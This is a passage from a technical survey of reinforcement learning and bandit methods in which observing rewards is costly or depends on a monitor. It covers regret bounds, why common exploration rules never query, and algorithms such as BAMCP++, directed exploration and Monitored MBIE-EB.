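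The timing of the look also matters. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Costly Probes* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025), the agent pays to see an arm's reward before deciding which arm to pull. Because this can improve the choice in the current round, a look may be worth paying for even in the last round, unlike a query in active reinforcement learning.

### Fixed gaps and unequal fees

The n^(2/3) rate describes the worst gap for each n, and that gap shrinks as n grows. If the arms stay the same while n grows, a good algorithm's regret grows only like log n. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, show what the fee does in this case. For any algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit, each worse arm eventually adds regret proportional to

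(Δ + c)/Δ² · log n.

Confirming which arm is best adds a similar term, c/Δ² for the smallest gap. Without a fee (c = 0), a worse arm adds 1/Δ, as in an ordinary bandit, so the fee multiplies that arm's contribution by 1 + c/Δ. At c = 1, this factor is 3 for a gap of 0.5 and 101 for a gap of 0.01.

Schur and colleagues also give a stronger argument for querying first and then stopping, one that no longer needs a prior. They build a second policy from any given policy. The second policy simulates the first but carries out only the pulls that the first one queries. It then picks one of the first policy's unqueried pulls at random and repeats that arm to the end. For any set of arms with fixed reward distributions, the second policy's expected regret is no higher than the first's.

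They let each arm have its own fee, and for independent arms the sum of the fees takes the place of k·c. Their worst-case lower bound also holds with as few as two arms. When the rewards of neighbouring arms are similar, the agent can learn about an expensive arm by querying cheap ones nearby. In one experiment, the regret of their cost-aware algorithm hardly changed as the expensive arms became dearer, while that of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width rose. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older algorithms, which assume a single fee and had to treat every arm as if it cost the maximum.)

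Schur and colleagues also claim to improve the dependence on the number of arms k, from k^(2/3) in the work of Tucker and colleagues to k^(1/3). For Fixed-N, this looks like a misreading. The K in its bound is the constant of the underlying algorithm. For UCB, that constant grows like √k up to logarithmic factors, so K^(2/3) already grows like k^(1/3).

Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, showed that one algorithm for bandits with paid observations can get both the n^(2/3) guarantee when rewards change arbitrarily and logarithmic regret when they don't, without knowing which situation it is in. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, extended this to problems where the best arm depends on a context described by d numbers. Both of their algorithms have a worst-case regret of order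 (c·k·d)^(1/3)·n^(2/3), up to logarithms. With fixed gaps, one achieves log n, but its guarantee becomes very weak if some contexts are rare. The other avoids that weakness, but its regret bound has a factor of (log n)³. Baudry and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm can achieve log n without being weakened by rare contexts.

### Free looks and unaffordable ones

As c approaches zero, the formula N = (n/2c)^(2/3) gives more queries than there are rounds. With a million rounds, this happens when the fee is below 0.0005, and the agent should then look every time. Setting N = n in n/√N gives √n, the usual rate for an ordinary bandit, which is what the problem becomes at c = 0. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* (2023) derives the same limit for Fixed-N.

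Krueger and colleagues note that when the fee is much larger than the gaps between arms, the problem becomes best-arm identification, where only the quality of the final choice matters. Ordinary bandit algorithms are not ideal for this because they soon concentrate on the arm that looks best, which keeps regret low during learning but leaves them with little evidence about the others. A 2011 theorem by Bubeck and others shows that the lower an algorithm's regret while it learns, the larger the error it must risk in its final choice. With a moderate fee, an algorithm has to balance the two.

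If the fee is larger still, the agent should never look. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that never queries can lose at most n, and c^(1/3)·n^(2/3) reaches n when c = n. The lower bound of Schur and colleagues therefore stops rising at about that point. For a Bayesian agent, querying often stops being worthwhile at a much smaller fee, as in example A, where a fee of 1.7 was already too high for ten rounds.

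In every round, such an agent pulls the arm its prior favours. If the prior is wrong, the agent never finds out, and its regret grows in proportion to n, as in a hopeless problem.

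## Why common learning rules never ask, and methods that do

If the fee is high enough, an agent never pays it and keeps its prior, however wrong that prior is. Under several popular learning rules, this happens at any fee, even a millionth of a reward. Schulze and Evans name three: optimism, Thompson sampling, and temporal-difference learning with random exploration. These rules do well in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent sees the reward of whatever it tries, but an agent that has to pay to see the reward can follow them forever without learning anything.

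### Three rules that buy no feedback

Suppose first that the agent knows everything about its environment. Every action comes in two versions, one with a query and one without. Both earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. If Q\*(s, a) is the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, then

Q\*(s, a with a query) = Q\*(s, a without a query) − c.

The best policy in a known environment therefore never queries. A learning rule that picks a guess about the environment and plans as if the guess were true never queries either.

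Optimism is a rule of this kind. The agent assumes that each uncertain reward is as high as it plausibly could be and takes the best action on that assumption. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees the reward of every arm it pulls, so it soon corrects an estimate that is too high. In example A, the unknown arm either always gives a reward of 1 (with probability 0.4) or always gives 0, and an optimistic agent assumes that it gives 1. The agent then values this arm at 1 without a query and 1 − c with one, and the safe arm at 0.5. It pulls the unknown arm without querying and receives ⊥, which gives it no reason to change its assumption, so it does the same in every later round.

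Thompson sampling draws one possible environment at random from the agent's beliefs and takes the best action for that environment. In example A, the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 in the drawn environment with probability 0.4. The agent then pulls that arm without a query, and otherwise it pulls the safe arm. Because it never queries, its beliefs never change, and it keeps choosing between the two arms at random.

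With ten rounds and c = 0.5, the expected true returns are:

| Rule | What it does in example A | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Pulls the unknown arm every time, unqueried | 4.0 |
| Thompson sampling | Pulls the unknown arm 40% of the time, unqueried | 4.6 |
| No exploration | Pulls the safe arm every time | 5.0 |
| Best plan | Queries the unknown arm once, then chooses | 6.2 |

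Both exploring rules do worse than an agent that doesn't explore at all.

Temporal-difference learning fails for a slightly different reason. Q-learning, the best-known version, keeps a table with an estimate of Q\* for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A step without a query supplies no reward for this update, so suppose the program uses each observed reward to update both the queried and unqueried versions of the action. The table will then always value the unqueried version c higher, because it has no entry for how much the agent would learn from a query.

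The agent may still query by chance. The common ε-greedy method takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-ranked action otherwise. With ε = 0.1, and half of the available actions being queries, the agent queries in one round out of 20. Over a million rounds, that is 50,000 queries, compared with the 6,300 given by the rough formula for c = 1. Lowering ε over time reduces the number, but the schedule doesn't depend on what the agent still needs to learn.

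All of these agents have the same goal as the agent in the table's last row, which does query, so their avoidance of feedback comes from the learning rule. Querying increases the true return whenever the answer is worth more than the query cost, but a rule that treats its current guess as the truth assigns every answer a value of zero.

### Actions that teach but cannot be best

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, trace the weakness to the fact that optimism and Thompson sampling only take actions that have some chance of being the best. In one of their examples, one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra action gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the index of the best action. This reward is never more than 1/2, but it immediately identifies the best action. Neither rule ever takes the extra action. They try the others one by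 one, and with K = 100 they fail about 50 times on average before they find the best one.

In that example, an agent using either rule at least learns something from each failure. In active reinforcement learning, the agent knows that every action that reveals a reward is worse than the same action without the query, so the same habit keeps it from ever choosing one. Parisi and colleagues found that optimism fails in the same way in their more general setting, and proposed basing exploration on how often the agent has tried each action instead.

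Russo and Van Roy's remedy, information-directed sampling, chooses action probabilities that minimize the square of the expected loss in the current round divided by the information gained about which action is best. If the only choice is whether to query the arm that looks best, the query probability is Δ/c (or 1, if Δ is larger than c), where Δ is the loss per round the agent expects from not knowing which arm is best. The agent sensibly queries less as it becomes more certain and as the fee c rises. But the formula doesn't account for how many rounds are left, so the agent might pay to query in the last round. Their performance guarantees also assume that the agent can work out its reward from what it observes, which isn't true of an agent that receives ⊥.

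Another remedy, the knowledge gradient, is to calculate how much one more look would improve the next choice. It makes the mistake described in example B, and Russo and Van Roy show that it can fail even when looking is free. In their example, one arm gives a reward half the time, and the other gives one either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If the agent assigns the better possibility a probability of 0.2, a single success would raise the second arm's expected reward only to about 0.46, still below the first arm's 0.5. The agent therefore values the look at zero and never tries the second arm, which loses it an average of 500 in reward over 10,000 rounds.

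With a query cost, an agent that decides by applying a fixed rule to its past observations can never correct such a mistake. As Tucker and colleagues point out, pulling an arm without querying gives the agent no new observation that could change its decision.

### Separating what to do from when to ask

The three rules can still choose which arm to pull, provided that something else decides when to query. Fixed-N already works this way.

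Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, proposed a rule for when an agent with a limited number of queries should make one. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for its estimates and queries when the range is wider than one divided by the square root of the available budget. They applied the rule to bandits and to reinforcement learning with many states. However, the agent uses its whole budget, even if that means querying in every round.

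*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) introduces BuFALU, an algorithm designed to avoid this waste. It compares the arm with the highest guaranteed average reward to the other arm with the highest plausible average. If their ranges no longer overlap, or if the remaining uncertainty is below a threshold, it pulls the first arm without querying. Otherwise it pulls and queries whichever of the two has the wider range.

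In a test over 100,000 rounds with one arm that always gave a reward of 1 and another that always gave 0, BuFALU made about 1/150 as many queries as the other algorithms. It lost four times as much reward by pulling the wrong arm, but earned more overall after query fees whenever the fee was above 0.0025. This is one of the easiest bandit problems, but Merlis and colleagues report similar behaviour with five random arms. When they added a second arm that also gave 1, BuFALU used its whole budget, because no number of queries can show that one of two equal arms is better.

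### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues built their rule for bandits around the cost of changing the agent's mind. The agent estimates m̂, the number of queries in a row that would bring the second-best arm's estimated average level with the best arm's. It queries if and only if

c·m̂ < α·R̂.

R̂ is the reward the agent expects to lose over the remaining rounds if it commits now to the arm that looks best, which equals the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for those rounds. The constant α is set by hand. While the inequality holds, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses which arm to pull and query. Once the inequality fails, the agent stays with the best-looking arm to the end.

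For m̂, they use

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2·minᵢ((Tᵢ + 1)·Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉},

where Tᵢ is the number of rewards the agent has seen from arm i and Δ̂ᵢ is how far that arm's estimated average falls short of the best. The square makes sense if one thinks of the estimate as drifting at random. To raise an average of T rewards by Δ, an arm has to get about T·Δ ahead of its past form, and a random walk typically needs about k² steps to get k ahead.

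After nine observations of the rival arm with a gap of 0.2, m̂ is 8, so at c = 2 changing the agent's mind would cost about 16. After 49 observations with the same gap, m̂ is 200 and the cost is 400. R̂ shrinks over time because fewer rounds remain and there is less doubt about the best arm, so the agent eventually stops paying to see rewards.

Unlike the knowledge gradient, this rule can recommend a look that would not change the agent's choice by itself, because it counts the cost of a whole series of looks. However, it leaves out the probability that the series would change the choice. In example B, the chance of three successes in a row was only 0.05. The constant α has to make up for this omission, and no single value can be right for every prior.

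### Deciding how often to query each state

With more than one state, the agent also has to decide which states to query in. Krueger and colleagues tried two approaches for environments where the agent already knows where its actions lead. In both, the agent chooses actions by Thompson sampling, and a separate method chooses the queries.

Simulated query rollout assumes the agent will query each action in each state the first N times it takes that action there, and looks for the best N. The agent draws possible environments from its beliefs, simulates the entire run in each for several values of N, and picks the value with the highest average return. This takes a lot of computation, so a version that needs less was also tested. In that version, the simulated agent learns rewards without having to visit the states, and the real agent can repeat the simulation before each episode to adjust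 N to the time left. Both versions use the same N everywhere, so they can't distinguish unavoidable states from ones that matter.

The other approach separately estimates the value of knowing each reward by comparing an agent that knows it with one that doesn't. The greedy estimate is how much the current agent would gain per episode from learning this one reward and nothing else. The omniscient estimate is how much the agent would gain from learning this reward if it already knew all the others.

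For example, suppose one route has two unknown rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and another route is known to give 1.6. Learning that one of the unknown rewards is 1 raises the first route's expected total to 1.5, which is still too low to change the agent's choice, so the greedy estimate is zero. The omniscient estimate assumes the agent already knows the other reward. There is a one-in-four chance that both rewards are 1, in which case learning the last one gains the agent 0.4, so the estimate is 0.1 for each reward. Knowing both is worth only 0.1 in total, so the two estimates together count the same gain twice.

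From either estimate, the agent calculates the number of times to query action a in state s:

N(s, a) = k·E·VOI / c.

VOI is the estimated value of the information per episode, E is the number of episodes remaining, and k is a constant that controls how readily the agent queries. If knowing a reward is worth 0.02 per episode, then with 1,000 episodes left and k = 1, the agent queries it 20 times at c = 1 and twice at c = 10. Krueger and colleagues set k to 1. Multiplying both sides by c shows that the agent then plans to spend as much on queries as it could gain from knowing the reward perfectly, so it would only break even if the queries taught it everything.

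### The experiments of 2016

The bandit experiments ran for 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. Rewards were 0 or 1, so at the higher cost 200 queries would cancel out the maximum possible total reward. Krueger and colleagues compared the mind-changing cost heuristic with three other methods. One was a version of the knowledge gradient that values several queries together. Another queried with probability 1/t in round t, or about ten times in the whole run. The last used DMED, an ordinary bandit algorithm, and stopped querying once DMED had narrowed the choice to one arm.

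The heuristic never quite beat the best of the others, but it was more reliable when the cost changed. The last two methods sometimes did badly because they ignore the cost. In a further test with six arms and c = 2, the heuristic did slightly better than DMED with a preset stopping time. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of α than DMED was to its stopping time. DMED's sensitivity matters in practice because the best stopping time depends on the gaps between the arms, which the agent doesn't know.

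The tests with several states used the long-Y, a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, and a 4×4 grid with rewards rising from 0 to 1 along the diagonal. All three had the same query costs and number of episodes. Two baseline agents had a fixed allowance averaging 25 queries per action in each state. The researchers had tuned this number by hand in earlier experiments, which would seldom be possible in a real application.

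The separate estimates did better on the long-Y but worse on the chain than the methods based on the simulated rollout, which takes less computation. On the chain, the separate estimates led to higher rewards before query costs, but the additional query costs exceeded the gain. Results on the grid were similar to those on the chain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help, which is consistent with the break-even calculation.

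An agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain when the query cost was high. The researchers attribute this to the task being difficult and the agent's prior being optimistic about the rewards. They also acknowledge that their estimates took shortcuts, assuming perfect knowledge of a reward when a few noisy observations provide less, and ignoring the cost of reaching a state. Each estimate used only one simulated environment, in which the information often happened to be useless, so the agent queried too little in the early episodes, when an answer is worth most. They conclude that it helps to update the query strategy during the run and to treat states differently, but warn against taking the results as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms.

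### Making beliefs part of the state

Schulze and Evans avoid separate query rules by defining a state as the agent's position in the environment together with its current beliefs. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent knows how this larger problem works even when it doesn't know the environment, because it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how each possible observation would change its beliefs.

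A query is no longer a pure loss here, because the state includes the agent's beliefs. Pulling an arm changes those beliefs only if the agent queries, so querying can affect what happens later. The best policy for this larger problem is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original one, and it queries exactly when doing so is worthwhile.

The difficulty is the number of belief states, which is far too large to go through one by one. Schulze and Evans therefore started from BAMCP, an algorithm that Guez, Silver and Dayan published in 2012. Before each real action, BAMCP simulates many possible futures and builds a tree of them:

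1. It draws a possible environment from the agent's beliefs.
2. It follows the tree from the present state, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new node.
4. It plays out the remaining steps with a quick, simple policy. This part is called a rollout.
5. It uses the total reward to update the average for every action along the path.

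Optimism is safe in the search tree because the program sees simulated rewards without a query cost and counts them even when the simulated agent doesn't query. With enough simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy.

### A vicious circle in the rollouts

With a realistic number of simulations, BAMCP almost never queries. Its rollout policy is a Q-learner trained on the rewards the agent has actually observed. Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle. The Q-learner improves only if the agent queries, the agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, and they do so only if the rollout uses the answers. An untrained Q-learner doesn't use them, so even if a simulated arm has given a reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is just as likely to pull the other arm.

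In their two-armed bandit, one look at the reward is worth 0.125 in each later round to an agent that acts on it. If the simulation chooses arms at random in those rounds, the look brings no benefit and the estimate includes only the fee of 0.5. Running more of these random rollouts doesn't correct the estimate, but it improves once the search tree is deep enough to include the rounds in which the agent would use what it learned.

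Schulze and Evans tested whether the query cost caused BAMCP's weakness by running it on an ordinary reinforcement learning problem called Double-Loop. The agent knows the rewards but not exactly where its actions lead, and the best policy is to go all the way around one of two loops. BAMCP did very well with loops of four steps, the length used in earlier research. With longer loops, its performance dropped quickly until it was no better than a simple Q-learner. The weakness therefore affects any exploration that is worthwhile only if the agent exploits the discovery many times, and queries are a particularly common example.

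The improved algorithm, BAMCP++, makes two changes. One is *delayed tree expansion*, which collects the results of several rollouts from a new node before the algorithm starts to favour some of that node's actions. Without this delay, one or two unlucky rollouts can make the algorithm dismiss a query too early, because a query has a definite cost but an uncertain benefit.

With *episodic rollouts*, each simulation gets its own copy of the Q-learner, which also learns from the rewards the simulated agent queries. If a simulated query reveals a good arm, the rest of that simulation tends to pull it, so the total return reflects the value of the information. This makes each rollout slower but doesn't affect the guarantee of eventual convergence, since the tree will in time cover everything the rollouts now estimate.

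### How well BAMCP++ does

The first test was the two-armed bandit, with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a query cost of 0.5 and up to 40 rounds. Both algorithms ran 200,000 simulations. With 30 rounds, BAMCP almost never queried, and its returns were closer to those of random choice than to the best possible. BAMCP++ came close to the score of an agent that queries three times and always pulls the better arm. Over 40 rounds, that agent would average 30.5 and random choice would average 20.

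BAMCP++ needed more than about 15 rounds to do this. In shorter runs it did no better than chance, even though a single query is worth its fee in runs of six rounds or more. With 15 rounds, it still rated the first query as a mistake after 100,000 simulations.

Tucker and colleagues later repeated this experiment with simpler algorithms. The mind-changing cost heuristic scored higher than BAMCP++ and also did well in shorter runs, with far less computation, so there is little reason to use a tree search for bandits. Fixed-N and Delta Max Regret did worse than chance at their usual settings. They matched or beat both older methods only after the researchers raised a parameter meant to be a probability to values such as 50. In longer bandit runs, the heuristic did better than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width at high query costs, but worse when the cost was 1 or less.

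The case for BAMCP++ rests on problems with several states. Schulze and Evans compared it with First-N, a Q-learner that queries each action in each state the first N times, and with a Q-learner that uses the mind-changing cost heuristic. Their version of the heuristic replaces m̂ with a constant tuned by hand, and R̂ with the number of episodes left times the gap between the highest possible return and that of the best known policy. The table shows the average returns for 25 random problems and for the larger versions of the two Fork environments, all with a query cost of 0.5:

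| Task | Highest possible return | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing cost heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 30 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 50 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

On the random problems, which had five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned more than the others without querying more, so it seems to have chosen its queries better. It also had an advantage because its prior was the distribution the researchers used to generate the problems. They tuned the heuristic separately for each task because it did poorly with a single setting, but it still came last on the random problems.

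On Early Fork, BAMCP++ fell from 79% of the highest possible return to 66% when the task grew from 30 to 50 episodes, while First-N rose from 79% to 86%. Schulze and Evans explain that the longer task, with ten states and 250 steps, has a vastly larger search tree, but BAMCP++ still had only 200,000 simulations per step, so it was less likely to find a good plan. First-N doesn't plan its queries, so it wastes some on rewards that don't matter, but over 50 episodes it has more time to make up for the query costs.

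The choice of tasks also favored First-N. All the rewards were either 0 or 1, which limits how much they can vary, and the best actions were rarely close in value, so a value of N tuned on the random problems worked well on all the tasks. Schulze and Evans note that the same environments could have had rewards with a variance of 1 in one state and 1,000 in another. An agent would then need a thousand times as many queries in the second state to estimate both averages equally well, so no single N would suit both states.

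## When a separate monitor decides which rewards are visible

In the settings described so far, an agent that pays the fee c always sees its reward. In practice, a request for feedback can fail because the supervisor has gone home, or the agent may have to cross a room and switch on a sensor before it can see any rewards. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends active reinforcement learning (ARL) to such cases. Its main example is a household robot whose owner is often out.

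### An environment and a monitor

A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) has two processes that run side by side. The environment is an ordinary MDP with states sᵉ, actions aᵉ and true rewards rᵉ. The monitor has its own states sᵐ, actions aᵐ and rewards rᵐ. If a supervisor gives the rewards, the monitor's state might be whether she is in the room, and a monitor action might be calling her over.

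Each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process.
2. The environment produces rᵉ, which depends only on sᵉ and aᵉ. The monitor produces rᵐ, which depends only on sᵐ and aᵐ.
3. The monitor function takes rᵉ, sᵐ and aᵐ and returns either a number or ⊥. The agent sees this result in place of rᵉ, but it always sees rᵐ.
4. Both states change. The environment's next state depends only on sᵉ and aᵉ, whereas the monitor's next state can depend on both states and both actions.

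The agent has to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ), summed over every time step.

As in ARL, unseen rewards count too.

ARL is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions. "Ask" has a monitor reward of −c and always reveals rᵉ, while "don't ask" has a monitor reward of 0 and always returns ⊥. The sum rᵉ + rᵐ is rᵉ − c if the agent asks and rᵉ if it doesn't, as in the true return.

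In other Mon-MDPs, a request to see a reward may fail, or the monitor reward may be positive. The agent may also have no action for requesting rewards and be able to reveal them only by acting in the environment, such as by walking to a button. Whether it sees a reward may then depend on something it did many steps earlier. The definition also allows a monitor that reports false reward values.

Keeping the two processes separate, rather than merging them into one large MDP, lets the agent use the fact that rᵉ doesn't depend on the monitor. The agent can use a reward it sees while the monitor is on to predict equally well what it will earn when the monitor is off. In a merged MDP, it would have no reason to assume this and could never check, because it sees no rewards with the monitor off. Parisi and colleagues add that an agent with a separate model of the monitor can try unfamiliar actions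 while the supervisor is present and stick to familiar ones when she isn't. It can also keep what it knows about the monitor when it gets a new task.

### Which problems an agent can learn to solve

Every Mon-MDP has an optimal policy, whose definition does not involve the monitor function. But if the monitor always returns ⊥, no agent can learn that policy.

Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy in any Mon-MDP with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions:

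- The agent can get from any joint state (a state of the environment together with a state of the monitor) to any other.
- The monitor function is ergodic, which means that an agent that explores forever will see the reward for every environment state and action, again and again.
- The monitor is truthful, so it returns either the true reward or ⊥.

The proof uses a version of Q-learning with a table called a reward model. For each environment state and action, the table holds the average of the rewards the agent has seen there, whatever the monitor was doing. The agent learns from this average at every step, including steps where it sees ⊥. If the agent keeps exploring, but less and less often, the averages approach the true average rewards and the policy approaches an optimal one.

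The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. For example, some changes to a reward don't affect the best policy, so an agent might still learn from a monitor that makes only those changes.

In three small grid problems, the method found an optimal policy within 10,000 steps in all 100 runs, while each of four simpler ways of handling ⊥ failed on at least one grid. An otherwise identical agent that always saw its rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

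### Two coins and a button

The proof relies on endless exploration and gives no method for exploring well. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor with a coin at each end to show how badly an agent can explore. The agent starts one step from the small coin on the left, and the large coin is at the far right. The agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but this incurs a negative reward. If it takes a coin without pressing the button, it still earns the coin's reward but sees ⊥.

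In a simplified version, the small coin gives a reward of 0.1 and the large coin gives 1. The large coin is four steps away, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an episode ends when the agent takes a coin. Pressing the button gives a reward of −1, takes no time and reveals the reward of the next coin. An optimistic agent assumes both coins give 1, the highest possible reward.

| Plan | Value the optimistic agent expects | Actual return |
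|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Take the right coin | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Press the button, then take the left coin | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Press the button, then take the right coin | −0.27 | −0.27 |

The agent takes the left coin because it is nearer. It observes ⊥ instead of a reward, so it never corrects its estimate and takes the left coin in every later episode.

The best policy is to walk to the large coin and never press the button, but the agent can find this policy only by pressing the button at least once. One look at the small coin would be enough. It would reduce the agent's reward by 1, but the agent would then receive 0.63 more in each later episode and make up the loss after two episodes.

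Making more rewards visible doesn't necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues describe a variant in which every empty cell has a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. An optimistic agent still goes left, even though the penalties get smaller to the right, because taking the small coin ends the penalties sooner. A reward model doesn't solve the problem either, since it can't accurately predict coin rewards the agent has never seen.

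### Exploration that ignores the reward

Their remedy is to let the agent explore without any regard to reward. The agent counts how often it has taken each joint action in each joint state, and the pair with the lowest count, N, becomes its goal. At time step t it calculates

β = log t / N.

If β is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, an agent at its millionth step explores only if it has tried some pair fewer than 14 times. The agent breaks ties between pairs in a fixed order, so it doesn't switch goals partway.

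To reach goals quickly, the agent learns a successor function for each pair:

S(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ · 1(the agent reaches the goal pair after k steps)].

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in the goal state and takes the goal action, and 0 otherwise. S is the expected return in an invented task that rewards only reaching the goal, and discounting makes reaching it sooner worth more. The agent can learn S by Q-learning, and no monitor can hide this reward, because the agent always knows its own state and action. In the corridor, pressing the button is one of the actions on the agent's list, so the agent will eventually press it, no matter how much it expects to lose.

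Parisi and colleagues prove that the exploration fades at the right speed. By time t, the agent has set off for any given pair at most (log t)/β̄ + 1 times, where β̄ is the threshold. If each trip takes at most D steps on average, the expected share of time spent exploring is below

(number of pairs) · D · ((log t)/β̄ + 1) / t,

which shrinks to zero. The agent still visits every pair infinitely often, so under the three earlier conditions it converges to an optimal policy.

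The researchers tested the method on small grids with one large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. Some grids also had toxic clouds, quicksand or a current that pushed the agent back. They ran each grid with all rewards visible and with five kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | How the agent gets to see rewards |
|---|---|
| Random | Each non-zero reward is visible half the time, free of charge |
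| Ask | The agent pays 0.2 to see the current reward |
| Button | A button in the corner turns monitoring on or off, and each step with monitoring on costs 0.2 |
| Many experts | The agent pays 0.2 to ask an expert, but only one is available at a time, chosen at random |
| Level up | The agent must perform the right sequence of actions at 0.2 each, and a mistake sends it back to the beginning |

The experiments compared directed exploration with five other exploration policies, with 100 runs of each. The other five were pure optimism, random exploration and three methods that add a bonus for rarely visited states or rarely tried actions. All six used a reward model to fill in the rewards that the monitor hid (⊥). Only directed exploration found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs on every grid and with every monitor.

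Optimism was the best method when every reward was visible and the environment had no randomness, as theory predicts. It no longer worked well with the random monitor, even though that monitor imposes no penalty and hides only half of the non-zero rewards. The agent's reward model is wrong at first, so its estimates of its return are wrong too. If it uses those estimates to choose where to explore, it may never see the rewards that would correct them.

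These results measure the quality of the learned policy. The researchers tested it at intervals with exploration switched off, so the results exclude what the agent paid to see rewards while learning, which ARL would count. Directed exploration gets around the failure of optimism without estimating the value of information or deciding whether seeing a reward is worth the cost. It tries everything about equally often, including monitoring in states the agent cannot avoid, and in the tests it was still exploring after it had found the optimal policy.

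### Rewards that no amount of exploring reveals

Some monitors never show certain rewards. Suppose the monitor always returns ⊥ for one cell of a grid, where the true reward could be +1 or −1. The best route may go through the cell if the reward is +1, but it goes around the cell if the reward is −1. The agent can't find out which reward is the true one, because everything it can observe is the same in both cases.

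Parisi and colleagues call two Mon-MDPs indistinguishable if, for every policy, each sequence of things the agent might observe has the same probability in both. A Mon-MDP is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in all the problems indistinguishable from it, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards and can only maximise the monitor's.

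By this definition, a problem can be solvable even if some reward is never visible, for example when the only hidden reward is in a state the agent cannot avoid. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* uses a stricter rule, under which a single reward that is never visible makes the problem unsolvable. That rule is simpler, but it classifies a problem as unsolvable even when the hidden reward could not change any decision.

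For unsolvable problems, both papers adopt the same goal, the minimax-optimal policy:

π* = arg max over policies π of the minimum, over problems m′ indistinguishable from the true one, of the expected return of π in m′.

The agent assumes the worst about the rewards it can never see and chooses the best policy under that assumption. Lowering a reward never raises any policy's return, so the worst case is always the one in which every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. The agent can therefore fill in those values and find the best policy with standard methods. If no rewards are permanently hidden, the minimax-optimal policy is the same as the optimal policy.

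In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see the result of going left. A minimax-optimal agent takes the gold.

### Optimism, pessimism and episodes for looking

An agent isn't told at the start which rewards are permanently hidden. If it has requested a reward 20 times and seen ⊥ each time, that reward may be permanently hidden, or the monitor may only rarely reveal it. Monitored MBIE-EB, the algorithm introduced in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, has to handle both possibilities.

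Monitored MBIE-EB builds on MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), which Strehl and Littman published in 2008. MBIE-EB estimates the rewards and transitions from experience and then plans as if each action gave slightly more reward than it has so far. The bonus is β/√N, where β is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, so it shrinks with each try. Monitored MBIE-EB uses separate bonuses for the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transitions, and the bonus for an environment reward shrinks only when the agent sees that reward.

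On its own, this would make the agent keep looking for permanently hidden rewards, because the bonus for them never shrinks. The algorithm therefore assumes that any reward it has never seen has the lowest possible value.

That creates the opposite problem, because at the start the agent has seen nothing. It would avoid many actions whose rewards it could perfectly well have observed. To prevent this, the algorithm sets aside some episodes for looking. In these episodes, the agent plans with an invented reward for seeing a true reward it has never seen before. After n failed attempts, the main part of this invented reward is

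1 − e^(−β/n),

with a different constant β. This is the highest plausible chance that the next attempt will succeed. With β = 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. Once it sees a reward, it stops assuming the worst about it and goes back to an estimate with an ordinary bonus.

In the remaining episodes, the agent follows the pessimistic plan. In practice, the number of looking episodes grows logarithmically with the total number of episodes, so they become rarer over time.

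### How long it takes

The paper proves the first bound on how many steps an agent needs to learn in a Mon-MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, Monitored MBIE-EB is within ε of the minimax-optimal return at all but about

|S|·|A|·H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

time steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, and H is the length of the longest episode. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest non-zero chance that the monitor reveals a reward. If a working monitor reveals some rewards only one time in 20, the bound is 20 times higher than if it always revealed them. A lower bound for a simple bandit problem shows that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

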